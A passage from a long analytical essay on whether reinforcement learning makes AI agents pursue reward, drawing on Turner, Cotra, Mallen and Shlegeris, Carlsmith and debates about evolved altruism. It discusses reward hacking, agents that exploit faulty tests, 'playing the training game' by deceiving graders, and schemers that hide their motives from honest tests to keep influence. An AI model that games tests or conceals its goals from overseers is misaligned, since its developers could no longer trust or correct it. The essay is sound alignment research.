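Turner also replies more directly to the argument from selection. Suppose an agent gets reward in training if and only if it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object around. Selecting for reward then selects equally strongly for reaching the goal and for reaching red objects. An agent with any of these aims would behave the same way, so the one that wants reward has no advantage. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, an essay from December 2025, starts from a similar observation. Some people predict that powerful AIs will pursue reward,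 others a mixture of context-dependent patterns or an almost arbitrary long-term goal, and all of them can point out that the resulting behaviour would be highly fit under reinforcement learning.

The weak point is the phrase "if and only if". Consider a coding agent with 100 tasks, each with its own tests and a reward of 1 for passing them. On 90 tasks, the agent can write working code and the tests accept nothing else. On six, the agent can't write working code but could fool the tests. On the remaining four, the tests wrongly reject working code and accept a particular wrong answer. An agent that wants only working code earns the reward on 90 tasks, and a reward-seeker that spots every fault earns it on all 100. If the agent acts on each motive in half of the episodes, the average reward is 0.95. The reward-seeking episodes average 0.05 above that and the others 0.05 below, so training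 favours reward-seeking.

The size of the reward-seeker's advantage depends on how well it can tell faulty tests from sound ones. Suppose it spots only half of the ten faulty sets of tests, and mistakes a sound set for a faulty one 6% of the time and loses the reward. It then earns 84.6 + 5 = 89.6 rewards per hundred tasks, slightly fewer than the agent that just writes working code. Sober and Wilson's condition that both detectors must be about equally accurate therefore matters here too. Turner's claim of equal selection is nearly true for an agent that can't tell where its grader will err, and it becomes less true as the agent gets better at finding the errors.

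But an agent could exploit grader errors without wanting reward. It might want the tests to pass, and care about neither working code nor the reward that follows. Such an agent still values an outcome, though not the one its developers intended. If it were as good at spotting faults as the reward-seeker, it would earn as much on all 100 tasks. Training can't favour one of these two motives over the other until the agent finds a way to change the recorded reward without passing the tests. Grader errors are therefore evidence against the agent wanting the intended outcome, but much weaker evidence that it will want reward.

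### Reward hacking and the second essay

By 2025, language models were exploiting their graders often enough that people asked Turner whether reward was the optimization target after all. He answered in a second essay on LessWrong, where he had also posted the first. The forum's index page *Reward Functions* dates the essays to 25 July 2022 and 19 December 2025.

Turner answers that "reward hacking" can mean either reward optimization or specification gaming. In reward optimization, an AI tries to increase the reward number for its own sake, perhaps by overwriting the reward function to always return the largest possible integer, or by searching for the input its reward model scores highest. Turner says that his 2022 essay was about reward optimization, and that almost all observed reward hacking is specification gaming, such as hardcoding the answers to tests.

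Telling a model to stop gaming specifications may achieve little. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2026) reports a reward hacking rate of 80% with the original prompt, 80% with a request not to cheat, and 95% with a request to use only methods that the task's designer probably intended. If the model had merely misunderstood what the designer wanted, the last request should have helped. But these rates don't show whether the model was pursuing reward or only a passing result.

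The boundary between Turner's categories isn't always clear. Suppose a developer asks a model to make a program run faster, and the model alters the timer so that it always reads zero. This is tampering with reward if the timer is part of the reward function, but an extreme case of specification gaming if the timer only supplies information to that function, as a camera might. *Confusion around the term reward hacking*, an essay from March 2026, divides the term differently, separating cases where reinforcement learning strengthens unwanted behaviour because it scores well from cases where a model cheats on a task described in its prompt. A model can cheat in this way after training has ended, when there may be no reward to pursue.

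Even clear cases of specification gaming leave the motive uncertain. In a comment on his own review of *Reward is not the optimization target*, Olli Järviniemi agrees with Turner that it isn't true by definition that agents pursue reward. But he thinks various forms of reward-seeking are very likely, and he counts Claude 3.7 Sonnet's hacking of unit tests as a real example. Turner says that this model, released by Anthropic in 2025, was the worst he had used for cutting corners, but he calls its behaviour specification gaming. An agent whose goal is to pass tests and an agent whose goal is reward would both hardcode the answers, so the behaviour can't show whether Järviniemi or Turner is right.

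A model's written reasoning is not decisive either. Turner gives four possible explanations for a model writing that some step will get it a higher reward. It may be using "reward" loosely to mean doing well, repeating a pattern from its pretraining text, seeking reward as a means to something else, or valuing reward for its own sake. He wrote that nobody had experimental data on reward optimization that doesn't involve tampering. OpenAI has since designed a test that makes a model choose between its grader and another authority, such as the user. It trains the model on synthetic documents in which the grader rewards one style of code and the other authority prefers a different one.

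In the second essay, Turner keeps three claims from the first: that reward is not by definition what a trained agent aims at, that reward functions in realistic settings don't represent goals, and that reinforcement learning won't produce systems that primarily optimize their reward signal. The first two are conceptual, and he says they would stand even if someone trained a reward optimizer. The third is a forecast, and he thinks tampering tests have supported it so far.

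He nevertheless thinks reward optimization is more likely than he did in 2022, for three reasons. First, language models learn from their pretraining text that smart AIs always try to get reward, and a model that sees itself as a smart AI may do the same. Second, models have proved easier to steer than he expected, so a developer could probably make one prioritize reward by instructing or training it to. Third, language models already have a concept of reward when reinforcement learning begins, so training can strengthen it. He still predicts that reinforcement learning won't spontaneously turn a model into a reward optimizer.

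The ease of steering matters mainly if a developer tries to build a reward optimizer. The two reasons about pretraining weaken the 2022 argument more. In that argument, the robot leaves its button alone only if it came to care about clean rooms before it came to care about reward. But a language model already has the concepts of clean rooms and reward when reinforcement learning starts. If training strengthened a desire for reward first, the model would have the same reason to protect that desire as the robot has to protect its interest in clean rooms.

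## The view that training favours reward-seeking, among other motives

A week before Turner posted his first essay, Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, argued nearly the opposite. *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI likely leads to AI takeover* (Cotra 2022) describes an imaginary company, Magma, that trains one very capable agent, Alex, on a wide range of tasks. People judge much of Alex's work, and their judgements supply the reward.

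Alex knows that it is a machine learning model, and it knows how Magma trains it and what sort of people grade it. Cotra calls this situational awareness, and she thinks the basic facts would be as obvious to such an agent as the fact that objects fall. She argues that training would then push Alex towards "playing the training game", which means making its behaviour look as good as possible to the graders and knowingly disregarding their intentions whenever that earns more reward.

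Playing the game earns more reward because graders make mistakes. Cotra suggests that if the Catholic Church had trained Alex in the 1400s, Alex would have earned more reward by keeping quiet about the Earth going round the Sun. Other mistakes are harder to notice. Suppose Alex can redesign a supply chain to save $1 million every month, at a 2% monthly risk of a shortage that costs $100 million. The new design loses $1 million a month on average. But a grader who only marks each month as better or worse than usual would mark 98 months out of 100 as better.

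Cotra thinks that playing the game would earn Alex more reward than honesty unless Magma removed every mistake that Alex could exploit. More thoughtful graders would make fewer mistakes, but Alex would still gain by finding the kinds of manipulation that they overlook. If Magma set traps, Alex would gain by learning to recognise them. Even if Magma removed every such opportunity, honesty would only earn as much reward as playing the game.

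This argument leaves out the reward an agent can lose by playing the training game. In the example of the 100 coding tasks, a reward-seeker that was poor at spotting faulty tests earned slightly less reward than an agent that just wrote working code. Cotra's argument is strongest for an agent that understands its graders better than they understand themselves, as she assumes Alex does.

Some people told Cotra that honesty might be a simpler or more natural strategy for a network to learn, so training would settle on it even if it earned slightly less reward. She replies that it would be dangerous to count on deep learning being strong enough to produce Alex but too weak to find a strategy that predictably earns more reward. She says her view would shift a lot if researchers could correctly predict many surprising results, in different areas, about what models learn from training. For example,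 they might show that a model can recognise red, reward it for approaching red objects, and correctly predict that it will approach purple ones instead.

All of this concerns Alex's behaviour, and Cotra does not conclude that Alex must want reward. She finds it very plausible that Alex would have a mixture of other motives, just as people came to want sex, companionship, money and prestige although natural selection favoured genetic fitness. Even an Alex that wanted to help people would have had to deceive them whenever deception earned more reward, or training would have pushed it away from acting on that wish. Turner's claim is about what agents will primarily value, so he and Cotra could both be right if an agent can maximise reward in training as a means to something else it values.

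### A graph from actions to influence

Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris developed a way of comparing these motives in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*. They treat an agent as a collection of cognitive patterns, computations that affect what it does. A pattern has a lot of influence if, in many situations, the agent would act very differently without it. A motivation is a pattern that favours actions it predicts will lead to a particular result. The result can be as large as world peace or as small as a closing bracket after every opening one. Mallen and Shlegeris mean this only as a description of behaviour and don't claim that the network has a separate part for each motive.

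They then ask which patterns will have influence in deployment, the period when people put the agent to use. For a coding agent whose reward is the number of tests passed plus a reward model's score, the main line of their causal graph is

$$\text{actions} \to \text{tests and score} \to \text{reward} \to \text{influence in deployment} \to \text{long-run results}$$

The arrow from reward to influence stands for the training update, which gives a pattern more influence if it favoured actions that earned more reward than average. The last arrow is there because whatever guides a widely used agent can affect the world for years.

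To estimate how fit a motive is, one finds its object on the graph and asks what a competent agent would do to get it. An agent that wants the tests to pass will write code that passes them, which raises its reward and so strengthens the motive. An agent that wants reward will do the same and will also try to produce what the reward model scores highly. An agent that wants the distant future to be full of paperclips, the stock example of an arbitrary goal, will try to earn reward too, because it needs influence in deployment before it can pursue that goal. A motive can therefore be fit whether its object comes before or after influence on the graph.

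An agent might also want something that the reward causes but that has no effect on training. Suppose the training program saves a copy of each reward in a log file after using it. An agent that wants a high number in the log might get one by passing the tests, and training would then strengthen that motive. It might instead edit the file, which would not lead training to strengthen the motive. The motive's fitness therefore depends on whether the agent can edit the log.

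On this graph, actions affect influence only through reward, so reward screens off the test results from influence. Sober and Wilson's principle requires a child's welfare to stand in the same relation to fitness, so it matters whether reward corresponds to fitness or to pleasure in their argument.

The definition of a motive is so broad that one can describe any agent as wanting, in each situation, to do what it does there. Mallen and Shlegeris regard this breadth as useful because it lets the framework cover habits as well as goals. But the framework predicts little until something else narrows down which motives an agent is likely to have.

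### Five agents and a faulty test

Suppose the task is to write a function that gives the number of days in any year. Nine of the ten tests are right, but the last expects 366 days for 1900, which was not a leap year. The reward is the share of tests passed plus a score between 0 and 1 from a reward model. The reward model gives 0.8 both to correct code and to code with a special case for 1900.

An agent that wants what its developers intended will write correct code and point out the mistake, earning 0.9 + 0.8 = 1.7. An agent that adds the special case earns 1.8. Mallen and Shlegeris describe three families of motives that could lead an agent to add it.

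Fitness-seekers want influence in deployment for its own sake, or something that directly leads to it, such as reward. If the agent wants reward, it adds the special case because doing so increases its reward by 0.1.

Schemers seek influence to bring about an outcome they want. The agent that wants paperclips adds the special case because training weakens motives that earn less reward, and it hopes to have influence later. It is a reward-seeker in the broad sense, since it acts on an expectation of reward, but it ultimately wants an outcome in the world. Mallen and Shlegeris use "reward-seeker" more narrowly, for agents that want reward for its own sake.

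The remaining family, called kludges, consists of combinations of narrower drives. An agent might have one drive to write working code, another to make failing tests pass and a third to write the sort of comments that reward models score highly. The agent adds the special case because a test is failing, without thinking about reward.

All of these agents write the same code and earn the same score of 1.8, so we can't tell from their scores which motive each one has. One way to distinguish the motives is an "honest test", in which developers truthfully offer the agent full reward for doing something harmful or useless. The table covers the case in which the agent believes the offer and knows that the developers will retrain it if it accepts.

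| What the agent ultimately wants | The faulty test for 1900 | An offer of full reward for sabotaging the code |
|---|---|---|
| What the developers intended | Writes correct code and reports the mistake | Refuses |
| Reward | Adds the special case | Accepts |
| Influence in deployment | Adds the special case, unless it expects the developers to object | Refuses |
| Paperclips in the distant future | Adds the special case, unless it expects the developers to object | Refuses |
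| Several narrow things | Adds the special case if one of them is passing tests | Accepts only if the offer happens to trigger one of its drives |

An honest test is much better at identifying an agent that wants reward than at showing that an agent that refuses is well-meaning, because a schemer would refuse too.

Training might also change an agent's beliefs without changing its motive. Suppose an agent wants to do what its developers want, but repeatedly gets less reward for correct code than for the special case. It may come to believe that they want the special case, much as Stich's hedonist might revise her belief about what her child wanted. It would stop writing the special case if the developers convinced it that they wanted correct code, whereas an agent that wanted reward would stop only if the special case no longer earned more reward.

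An agent with the intended motive earns less reward only because the test is wrong. If the developers corrected the test, code without the special case would earn 1.8 too. They could also use inoculation prompting, which here means telling the agent during training to fit its code to the tests, even wrong ones. An agent that follows instructions would then add the special case and lose no reward.

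### Nearby targets

Mallen later argued that anyone who takes reward-seeking seriously should take several neighbouring motives just as seriously. In Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers*, published by his AI safety organisation in January 2026, he distinguishes agents that want reward on the current episode from agents that want a high return on the current action. The return is the sum of the rewards from that action onwards, with later rewards discounted:

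$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \cdots$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, and $\gamma$ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. Suppose $\gamma$ is 0.9 and the agent can get a reward of 1 now or 1.05 at the next step. Waiting gives the larger reward but a return of only 0.945, so training that reinforces actions by their return favours taking 1 now. An agent that wanted the highest total reward would wait, and training would make it less likely to wait next time. But developers usually give a language model one reward at the end of the episode. Wanting the highest total and wanting the highest return then lead to the same behaviour, so training can't favour either.

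Wanting influence in deployment becomes a serious alternative to reward-seeking once the graph includes developers' decisions. Developers test an agent before release and retrain it or hold it back if they dislike what they see, so reward no longer fully determines influence. An agent that accepts the offer in an honest test gets its reward but loses its place in deployment, while one that wants influence hides its motive and keeps its place.

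Mallen thinks that agents that want reward would probably reveal their motive at first, because they would take such offers and might tamper with their rewards fairly openly. He worries that if developers keep retraining until the warning signs disappear, they may end up with an agent that wants influence, a schemer, or a reward-seeker that no longer trusts honest tests.

He doesn't expect real agents to have a single clear motive. An agent might care about reward in proportion to the probability it assigns to being in training. If it put that probability at 2%, its other motives would largely determine its behaviour, for better or worse. Another agent might always act as though it were in training, however strong the evidence against this. Training favours the second agent because it never stops pursuing reward in the mistaken belief that it has left training, but the advantage is small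 if agents in training are rarely confident that they have left.

### What else decides

Several motives can earn equally high reward, so we can't tell from reward alone which one an agent will have. Mallen and Shlegeris compare their approach to Bayesian inference, in which a conclusion depends on the starting probabilities as well as the evidence. In this comparison, fitness corresponds to the evidence, and various other influences set the starting probabilities.

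Pretraining is one influence, because it affects how often the agent tries a behaviour when reinforcement learning starts. In the task about the days in a year, suppose one weight sets how often the agent adds the special case, and the training program uses the robot's update rule with a learning rate of 0.5. Adding the special case always raises the reward by 0.1. An agent that starts by adding it 20% of the time takes roughly 130 attempts to reach 50%. An agent that starts at 1% takes about 2,200, and one that starts at 0.01% takes about 200,000. Mallen and Shlegeris think that many current models finish reinforcement learning without ever trying some of the cheats that would have increased their reward.

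Anthropic's persona selection model gives pretraining an even larger role. In this account, a network learns to simulate many characters during pretraining, and post-training then refines one of them, the assistant. Anthropic is less confident about whether post-training also adds goals, and whether the account will remain a good one as post-training becomes longer and more intensive.

General motives have an advantage when training is varied, as Turner partly granted. An agent may meet a kind of task for which it has no suitable drive, but still work out what would earn reward. Training then strengthens whatever led it to do so. But developers may use only a few kinds of grader, and then one drive for each kind could be enough. For example, an agent could do very well with one drive to pass tests and another to get high scores from the reward model.

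Schemers might be likely simply because so many goals would lead to scheming. In *Scheming AIs* (2023), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith compares this to having ten Mexican and a hundred Chinese restaurants within ten miles of home. The nearest is probably Chinese, but it may be Mexican if all the Chinese restaurants are in one distant neighbourhood. Scheming goals could be similarly clustered, because an agent that cares only about the current episode would have to start caring about the distant future before it could have any of them.

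Carlsmith gives the counting argument some weight, but he also shows how easily training could overcome it. Suppose there were 2¹⁰⁰ scheming goals for every goal of another kind. A hundred updates that each ruled out half of the remaining scheming goals would cancel the difference, and a training run may involve millions of updates. This example doesn't establish whether updates do work against scheming. One reader of Mallen and Shlegeris's essay objected that counting arguments are valid only if they begin from what neural networks tend to learn. That seems right, since we can infer little from the number of possible goals if a network is far more likely to learn some than others.

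Schemers are at a disadvantage in speed because they have to work out why earning reward serves their further goal. Carlsmith roughly estimates that if this extra reasoning takes ten steps in a network that can take at most 10,000 in a row, it uses about 0.1% of the available computation. A schemer's goal might be simpler, but Carlsmith estimates that this would free up at most 0.0001% of the network's weights. He therefore guesses that the difference in speed matters more, though he thinks both effects could be too small to affect the outcome.

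Garson's reply to Stich also applies here, with the schemer in the hedonist's place, because the schemer's longer route has more parts that can fail. The extra parts may also be lost through disuse. If a schemer never needs to do anything in training except earn reward, it may lose the reasoning that connected reward with its original goal and come to want reward for its own sake.

The same consideration favours narrow drives over wanting reward, since an agent with a drive to fix failing tests doesn't have to think about the grader. Carlsmith imagines two people who stack bricks in a desert for a million years. One loves the work, and the other does it for a payment at the end that he will spend on making paperclips. Carlsmith would bet on the one who loves it, because that person's tastes and habits all concern bricks. He doesn't put much weight on the comparison, and people who work only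 for money are often very good at their jobs.

The order in which an agent learns things may also matter. If training penalises an agent early for a clumsy cheat, the agent may never try a subtler version that would have earned reward. Mallen and Shlegeris accept that their graph won't be much help if each update depends heavily on the motives that earlier updates produced. Turner's robot, which leaves its button alone because it already cares about clean rooms, is one such case.

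The graph also leaves out reflection. In May 2026 Mallen said he wished he had made this clearer, because reflection and deliberation might be the dominant cause of an AI's motives. An agent that can think about what it wants may give up a motive that training gave it, just as a doctor who chose medicine for the prestige may later decide that prestige isn't worth having. In *Fitness-Seekers*, he had suggested that wanting reward might not survive much reflection. An agent that wants immediate reward has little reason to make sure it will still want reward later, whereas an agent with a long-term goal has a reason to preserve that goal. It is also unclear what "reward" would mean to an agent that had gained full control of its own reward process.

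### Evolution given more time

Turner pointed out that natural selection favoured genetic fitness without producing people who want it. Carlsmith imagines human technology staying at its present level while selection acts on people for vastly longer, and considers three kinds of people who might come to dominate.

- People who value genetic fitness for its own sake. They correspond loosely to agents that want reward, or that want exactly the goal their developers specified.
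- People who value something closely correlated with fitness, such as having as many children as possible, and who don't pursue fitness even as a means. They correspond to agents with other goals that happen to earn high reward.
- People with long-term goals who pursue fitness in order to gain power for their values. They correspond to schemers.

Men with these motives would behave differently if they could donate to a sperm bank. A man who valued his genetic fitness would donate as often as he could. One who wanted to raise many children might not donate, and might even adopt. A man who wanted his religion to prevail would have a large family, but he would donate only if he expected the children to grow up in the faith.

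Carlsmith thinks people today most resemble the second kind, although the things they want, such as pleasure and status, are poor guides to fitness. Most people could easily have more children than they do. Suppose a faithfully inherited desire for children raised the number of offspring by 10%. It would spread from 1% to 99% of the population in about 96 generations, or 2,400 years at 25 years a generation. If a desire for fitness itself then added another 0.1%, that desire would take about 230,000 years to spread as far. With these invented numbers, people who want many children would dominate long before people who want fitness.

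But selection might not stop there, and Carlsmith finds it plausible that ideological groups with long-term plans would eventually win. He notes that many of the groups that come closest to maximising reproduction today seem to be of this sort. He is unsure which outcome is most likely.

Carlsmith also warns that the comparison with training is loose. Natural selection acts on genomes, which build brains that then learn values, while training adjusts the network directly. Culture also spreads values between people who aren't related, and nothing in human evolution clearly corresponds to an AI's chance of escaping its developers' control. In a closer comparison, selection would act directly on whole brains that could represent all three kinds of goal from the start. He finds it easier to imagine people in that world valuing something very close to genetic fitness. A language model is closer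 to that situation because it already has a concept of reward.

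## Whether reward in training is like fitness or like pleasure

Carlsmith compares agents that want reward to people who value genetic fitness, which treats reward as the counterpart of fitness. This is natural because reward determines which patterns training strengthens. But reward also resembles pleasure, in that it is a signal that arrives during an agent's training and changes what the agent does next. Sober and Wilson's argument favours wanting whatever matters directly for fitness and counts against wanting pleasure. Whether it supports or undermines reward-seeking therefore depends on whether we compare reward to fitness or to pleasure.

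### Reward in the place of fitness

In the bacterium's case, oxygen screens off depth from survival. Sober and Wilson did not apply this idea to machine learning, and the conclusion below is not theirs, but it takes only a short step to reach. The policy-gradient update depends on the situation, the action and the reward. It does not depend on whether the room is really clean. With the training program's other settings fixed,

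$$\Pr(\text{strengthened} \mid \text{action}, \text{reward}, \text{clean room}) = \Pr(\text{strengthened} \mid \text{action}, \text{reward})$$

So once reward is held fixed, task success makes no further difference to selection. Reward therefore corresponds to oxygen and the clean room to depth, since a clean room helps a motive survive training only because it usually leads to a press of the button. If its other conditions hold, the principle favours an agent that aims at reward over one that aims at clean rooms. Anyone who wants to use Sober and Wilson's argument to support Turner's conclusion needs a reason to reject this analogy.

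Screening off can fail for the robot as it can for the bacterium. If the engineer also inspects the floors every evening and scraps robots that leave them dirty, a clean floor helps the robot's motives survive in a way that does not depend on reward. Swimming down would likewise help the bacterium if predators gathered near the surface.

### When it pays to aim at the grader

Suppose each episode offers two answers, only one of which does what the developers intended. The grader rewards exactly one answer per episode, and in 95% of episodes it rewards the intended one. Suppose also that agents are equally skilled, meaning each can produce whichever answer it chooses.

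Suppose the grader errs in 5% of episodes. An agent that aims at the intended outcome, and always recognises it, earns a reward in the other 95%. An agent that aims at the grader earns a reward whenever it correctly predicts which answer the grader will reward, so it does better only if its predictions are right more than 95% of the time. At 97%, for example, it earns 20 more rewards per thousand episodes. If the grader never errs, aiming at the grader has no advantage, because the agent that aims at the outcome already earns every reward.

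The threshold is lower if agents sometimes misjudge the task. Let $a$ be the probability that an agent recognises the intended answer, and $c$ the share of episodes in which the grader rewards that answer. If the agent's mistakes are independent of the grader's, aiming at the outcome earns a reward with probability

$$q^* = ac + (1-a)(1-c)$$

and aiming at the grader pays only for an agent whose predictions of the grader are right more often than this. With $a = 0.9$ and $c = 0.95$, the threshold is 86%. The formula is the one for the bacterium's depth detector, with the grader in place of oxygen. An agent that could predict the grader as well as it judges the task, 90% of the time, would be four percentage points better off.

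But equal accuracy is harder to assume here. The bacterium could detect oxygen without knowing its depth, whereas an agent usually predicts what the grader will reward by working out the right answer. If it judges the task correctly 90% of the time and expects the grader to reward whatever it judges right, its predictions of reward are right 86% of the time and it gains nothing from seeking reward. The reward-seeker's predictions depend on its judgment of the task, much as the hedonist parent's feelings depended on what she believed about her child. Reward is closer to the update than the clean room is, but the robot may be able to detect the clean room more easily.

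To gain anything, the agent needs information about where the grader makes mistakes. An agent that knows the right answer could give it by default and switch only when it suspects a mistake. Switching increases its reward on average if these suspicions are right more than half the time. In a thousand episodes, a grader that is right 95% of the time makes 50 mistakes. If the agent spots 25 of them, it can wrongly suspect up to 25 of the 950 correct verdicts, or 2.6%, without losing reward overall. With a grader that is right 99% of the time, an agent that spots half of the mistakes can wrongly suspect only five of the 990 correct verdicts, or 0.5%. Improving the grader therefore leaves the reward-seeker less to gain and requires it to have a lower rate of false alarms.

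Whether an agent can exploit grading mistakes also depends on how predictable they are. If a tired human grader reverses a random 5% of verdicts, nobody can predict which ones, so no agent can reliably score above 95%. But if a set of tests always treats 1900 as a leap year, an agent that discovers this can exploit it every time.

Even a real advantage may be small. Suppose the agent spots 25 of the 50 mistakes and wrongly suspects ten sound verdicts, for a net gain of 15 rewards per thousand episodes. If a single weight sets how often the agent aims at the grader, starting at 1%, and the robot's update rule applies with a learning rate of 0.5, the agent takes about 14,000 episodes to reach 50%. If reasoning about the grader also makes its answers longer, a length penalty of 0.02 per episode would turn the gain into a loss.

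### Learning to seek reward

*Physics of RL*, an essay built around a toy model of training, argues that the advantage of reward-seeking changes with practice. The model divides episodes into those in which the agent reasons about reward and those in which it relies on "local" skills suited to the task. The skill gap is the expected reward in the first kind of episode minus the expected reward in the second. Reward-seeking has an advantage when this gap is positive, which restates the break-even condition.

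In the model, reward-seeking can win either by starting with an advantage that local skills do not erase in time, or by starting with none and improving faster. Even a perfect grader could therefore favour reward-seeking for a while, if thinking about the grader helped an agent learn more quickly what a task required. The comparison above excluded this possibility by assuming equal skill.

The essay also reports simulations with up to 10,000 training environments. Reward-seeking became more common as the number of environments grew, provided it gave an advantage on average and carried over between environments at least as well as local skills did. The rarer it was at the start, the more environments it needed.

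The model's result depends heavily on these assumptions. One reader pointed out that arithmetic also carries over well between tasks, although it isn't reward-seeking. The model also assumes that getting better at a task doesn't help an agent that reasons about reward, which the essay concedes is probably unrealistic. Allowing that benefit would make reward-seeking easier to reach and bring the model closer to the ordinary case, in which an agent predicts its grader's judgment by knowing the right answer.

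When neither motive earns more reward, chance early in training may determine which one a model learns. *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* illustrates a rich-get-richer pattern, in which the solution a model learns can depend on which strategies it happens to try first.

### Targets on either side of reward

The reversed principle can also favour targets other than reward. Mallen, writing for Redwood Research, applies screening off to training itself and finds that an action's return can be a closer target than the reward on the whole episode. Some training programs also limit how much a large reward can reinforce an action. If the program treats any reward more than 2 above average as exactly 2 above, an agent that takes extra trouble to earn 5 above average gets no extra reinforcement. Taken to its limit, the principle would favour an agent that wanted its own motives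 strengthened. But aiming at a closer target is an advantage only if it leads to different actions during training than aiming at reward would.

An agent that only wants the tests to pass can do as well in training as one that seeks reward, and it may find test results easier to predict than reward.

The reversal also doesn't exclude a desire for the intended outcome. Sober and Wilson's step from altruism to pluralism applies here too. An agent that wants working code and also wants tests to pass can rely on the first desire when the tests are sound and on the second when they are faulty. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* similarly suggests that a less influential collection of unintended motives could make up for the shortcomings of intended ones. The conclusion corresponding to Sober and Wilson's would then be that training with a predictably faulty grader is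 unlikely to produce agents with purely intended motives. This is much weaker than a prediction that they will care mainly about reward.

### Reward in the place of pleasure

Over many generations, natural selection shapes the desires and feelings that the parents in Sober and Wilson's argument are born with. Pleasure and pain then shape what each parent comes to want within a lifetime. In the pleasure analogy, a training run corresponds to a lifetime, and the reward function corresponds to the inherited wiring that makes sugar pleasant and burns painful.

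Hamidi and Deacon (2025), in *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, point out that researchers ultimately attribute an animal's motivation to evolution, whereas an engineer supplies an artificial agent's reward function. They also discuss theories in which patterns of brain activity copy themselves, vary and compete within an animal's lifetime. If these theories are right, evolution and learning are less distinct than the analogy suggests.

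Under Garson's reinforcement hedonism, a signal can shape every desire without anyone desiring it. Unlike inferential hedonism, the theory doesn't require people to believe that getting what they want will bring them pleasure.

Garson pictures a pool of inborn and acquired desires in which desires with no link to pleasure gradually disappear. The pleasure need not come from satisfying the desire. A monk who never has sex may want it all his life because imagining it is pleasant enough to sustain the desire. Someone may even want revenge while knowing they would not enjoy it.

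*Evolution, Altruism and “Internal Reward” Explanations* (Brunero 2002) contains an earlier version of the distinction. Alice wants her father to be healthy because his health will make her mother happy. Barry wants his father to be healthy, and having this desire gives him a warm feeling. Only Alice treats her father's health as a means to something else.

Brunero then imagines a parent whose desire to help her child exists only because it brings such feelings. She acts just as Sober and Wilson's altruist does, and natural selection acts only on behaviour, so he argues that it can't favour one parent over the other. If Sober and Wilson reply that one parent would care for her child more reliably, psychologists could in principle observe that difference too. This doesn't show that the parent Brunero imagines is selfish, because the feeling may sustain her desire without being what she wants.

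Reinforcement hedonism is true of a trained robot almost by construction, because reward determines which motives training strengthens, whether they concern clean rooms or button presses. But the analogy is imperfect once training ends, because a model with fixed weights keeps its motives whether or not anyone rewards them. In Garson's account, a person's desire soon disappears if it no longer brings pleasure.

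### What the rats wanted

Garson's main evidence comes from the neuroscientist Anthony Dickinson, who studied how rats learn the value of food and drink. In a 1991 experiment with Bernard Balleine, rats that had worked for sugar water drank some and then became ill, which gave them an aversion to it. Before the test, some rats tasted the sugar water again, while others had only plain water. Only the rats that had tasted the sugar water again became less willing to work for it. The others apparently still wanted it, even though it would now make them feel sick.

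The lecture notes *Preference vs Aversion* recount a similar experience of Dickinson's. He ate watermelon for the first time, drank red wine soon afterwards and became ill. The next day he was thirsty and walked back to the melon stall. His appetite faded when he saw the slices, and when he took a bite he found that he couldn't stand the taste.

Dickinson explains such cases by distinguishing two systems. The animal uses one to pursue goals, based on its beliefs about how to reach them. The other consists of reflexes, habits and learned reactions, which generally serve the body's needs. Pleasure and pain connect the two systems by changing how much the animal values a goal. When the rat tastes the sugar water and feels sick, it learns to value sugar water less. Garson concludes that pleasure can regulate an animal's desires even if the animal doesn't desire pleasure itself.

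An inferential hedonist can explain the same behaviour. The rat may have wanted sugar water because it expected pleasure from it, and tasting it may have corrected that expectation. Garson accepts this objection, which he credits to Chandra Sripada. He still takes the experiments to favour reinforcement hedonism because he thinks other arguments, including Sober and Wilson's, already give reason to reject inferential hedonism. He can reason this way about people, but doing so about robots would be circular, since it is unclear whether Sober and Wilson's argument applies to them.

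*Incentive Learning vs Dead Sea Salt Experiment* compares two further experiments, which suggest that changing what a rat wants sometimes requires experience and sometimes doesn't. In one, by Dickinson and Balleine, hungry rats learned to press a lever for sugar water and pull a chain for food pellets. When the rats were later thirsty instead of hungry, and neither the lever nor the chain delivered anything, they pressed the lever no more often than they pulled the chain. Other rats that had previously had sugar water and pellets while thirsty pressed the lever much more. The rats seem to have needed direct experience to learn that sugar water is especially good when they are thirsty.

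In the other experiment, published in 2013, Mike Robinson and Kent Berridge used rats that had never been short of salt. A small stick came out of the cage wall for eight seconds, and then a device sprayed extremely salty water into the rat's mouth. The rats came to dread the stick, and one stayed pressed against the opposite wall. The experimenters then injected chemicals that made the rats feel severely short of salt. The rats ran to the stick almost at once and gnawed it, although they had never tasted salt while they needed it.

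The salt experiment poses a problem for the claim that only pleasure can maintain or strengthen a desire, because pleasure had had no chance to reinforce any liking for the stick. A reinforcement hedonist could reply that gnawing a nearby stick is closer to a reflex than to pursuing a goal. The experiments do not show how much of an animal's wanting comes from each system.

### Why the argument doesn't refute reinforcement hedonism

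Garson thinks Sober and Wilson's argument can't count against reinforcement hedonism, at least not straightforwardly, even though a desire that lasts only as long as it brings pleasure looks fragile. Sober and Wilson could decide between their altruist and their hedonist on reliability because the two use the same machinery and so need about the same resources.

The rival to reinforcement hedonism is a mechanism that maintains desires without depending on pleasure, or without depending on pleasure alone. It might take more or less energy to build and run than a hedonistic mechanism. Without evidence about the energy each requires, we can't tell from the rival's reliability alone whether it was more likely to evolve.

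Garson doesn't rule out such a mechanism. In Berridge's account of addiction, repeated use makes the brain's dopamine system so sensitive to a drug that craving outlasts enjoyment. Garson also says his view would be undermined if a single brain signal caused both pleasure and the strengthening of desires, without either causing the other. Pleasure would then not be what maintains desires.

The program's code shows how reward enters the update, so there is no comparable uncertainty about training. It is uncertain what plays the role of natural selection. The pleasure analogy leads to Sober and Wilson's conclusion only if some process favours agents that want the intended outcome over agents that want reward. The update rule can't be that process, because it strengthens whatever leads to reward.

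Developers are the obvious candidates for the role of natural selection, since they compare models and keep those that work well. Suppose a reward-seeker cheats on the 5% of tasks where its usual grader makes mistakes. If the developers check a thousand of its answers by hand, they will find about 50 bad ones and may discard the model. But a reward-seeker that recognises the check and cares about the developers' verdict will give good answers while the check lasts.

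Developers can select only on outcomes they measure. Natural selection doesn't have this problem, because a child whose parents don't feed it goes hungry whether or not anyone records it. Developers' checks are another grader, so the break-even condition applies to them too. The pleasure analogy therefore gives reason to expect outcome-valuing agents only to the extent that developers can detect the training grader's mistakes and agents can't predict the mistakes that remain.

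### Reward as evidence of something else

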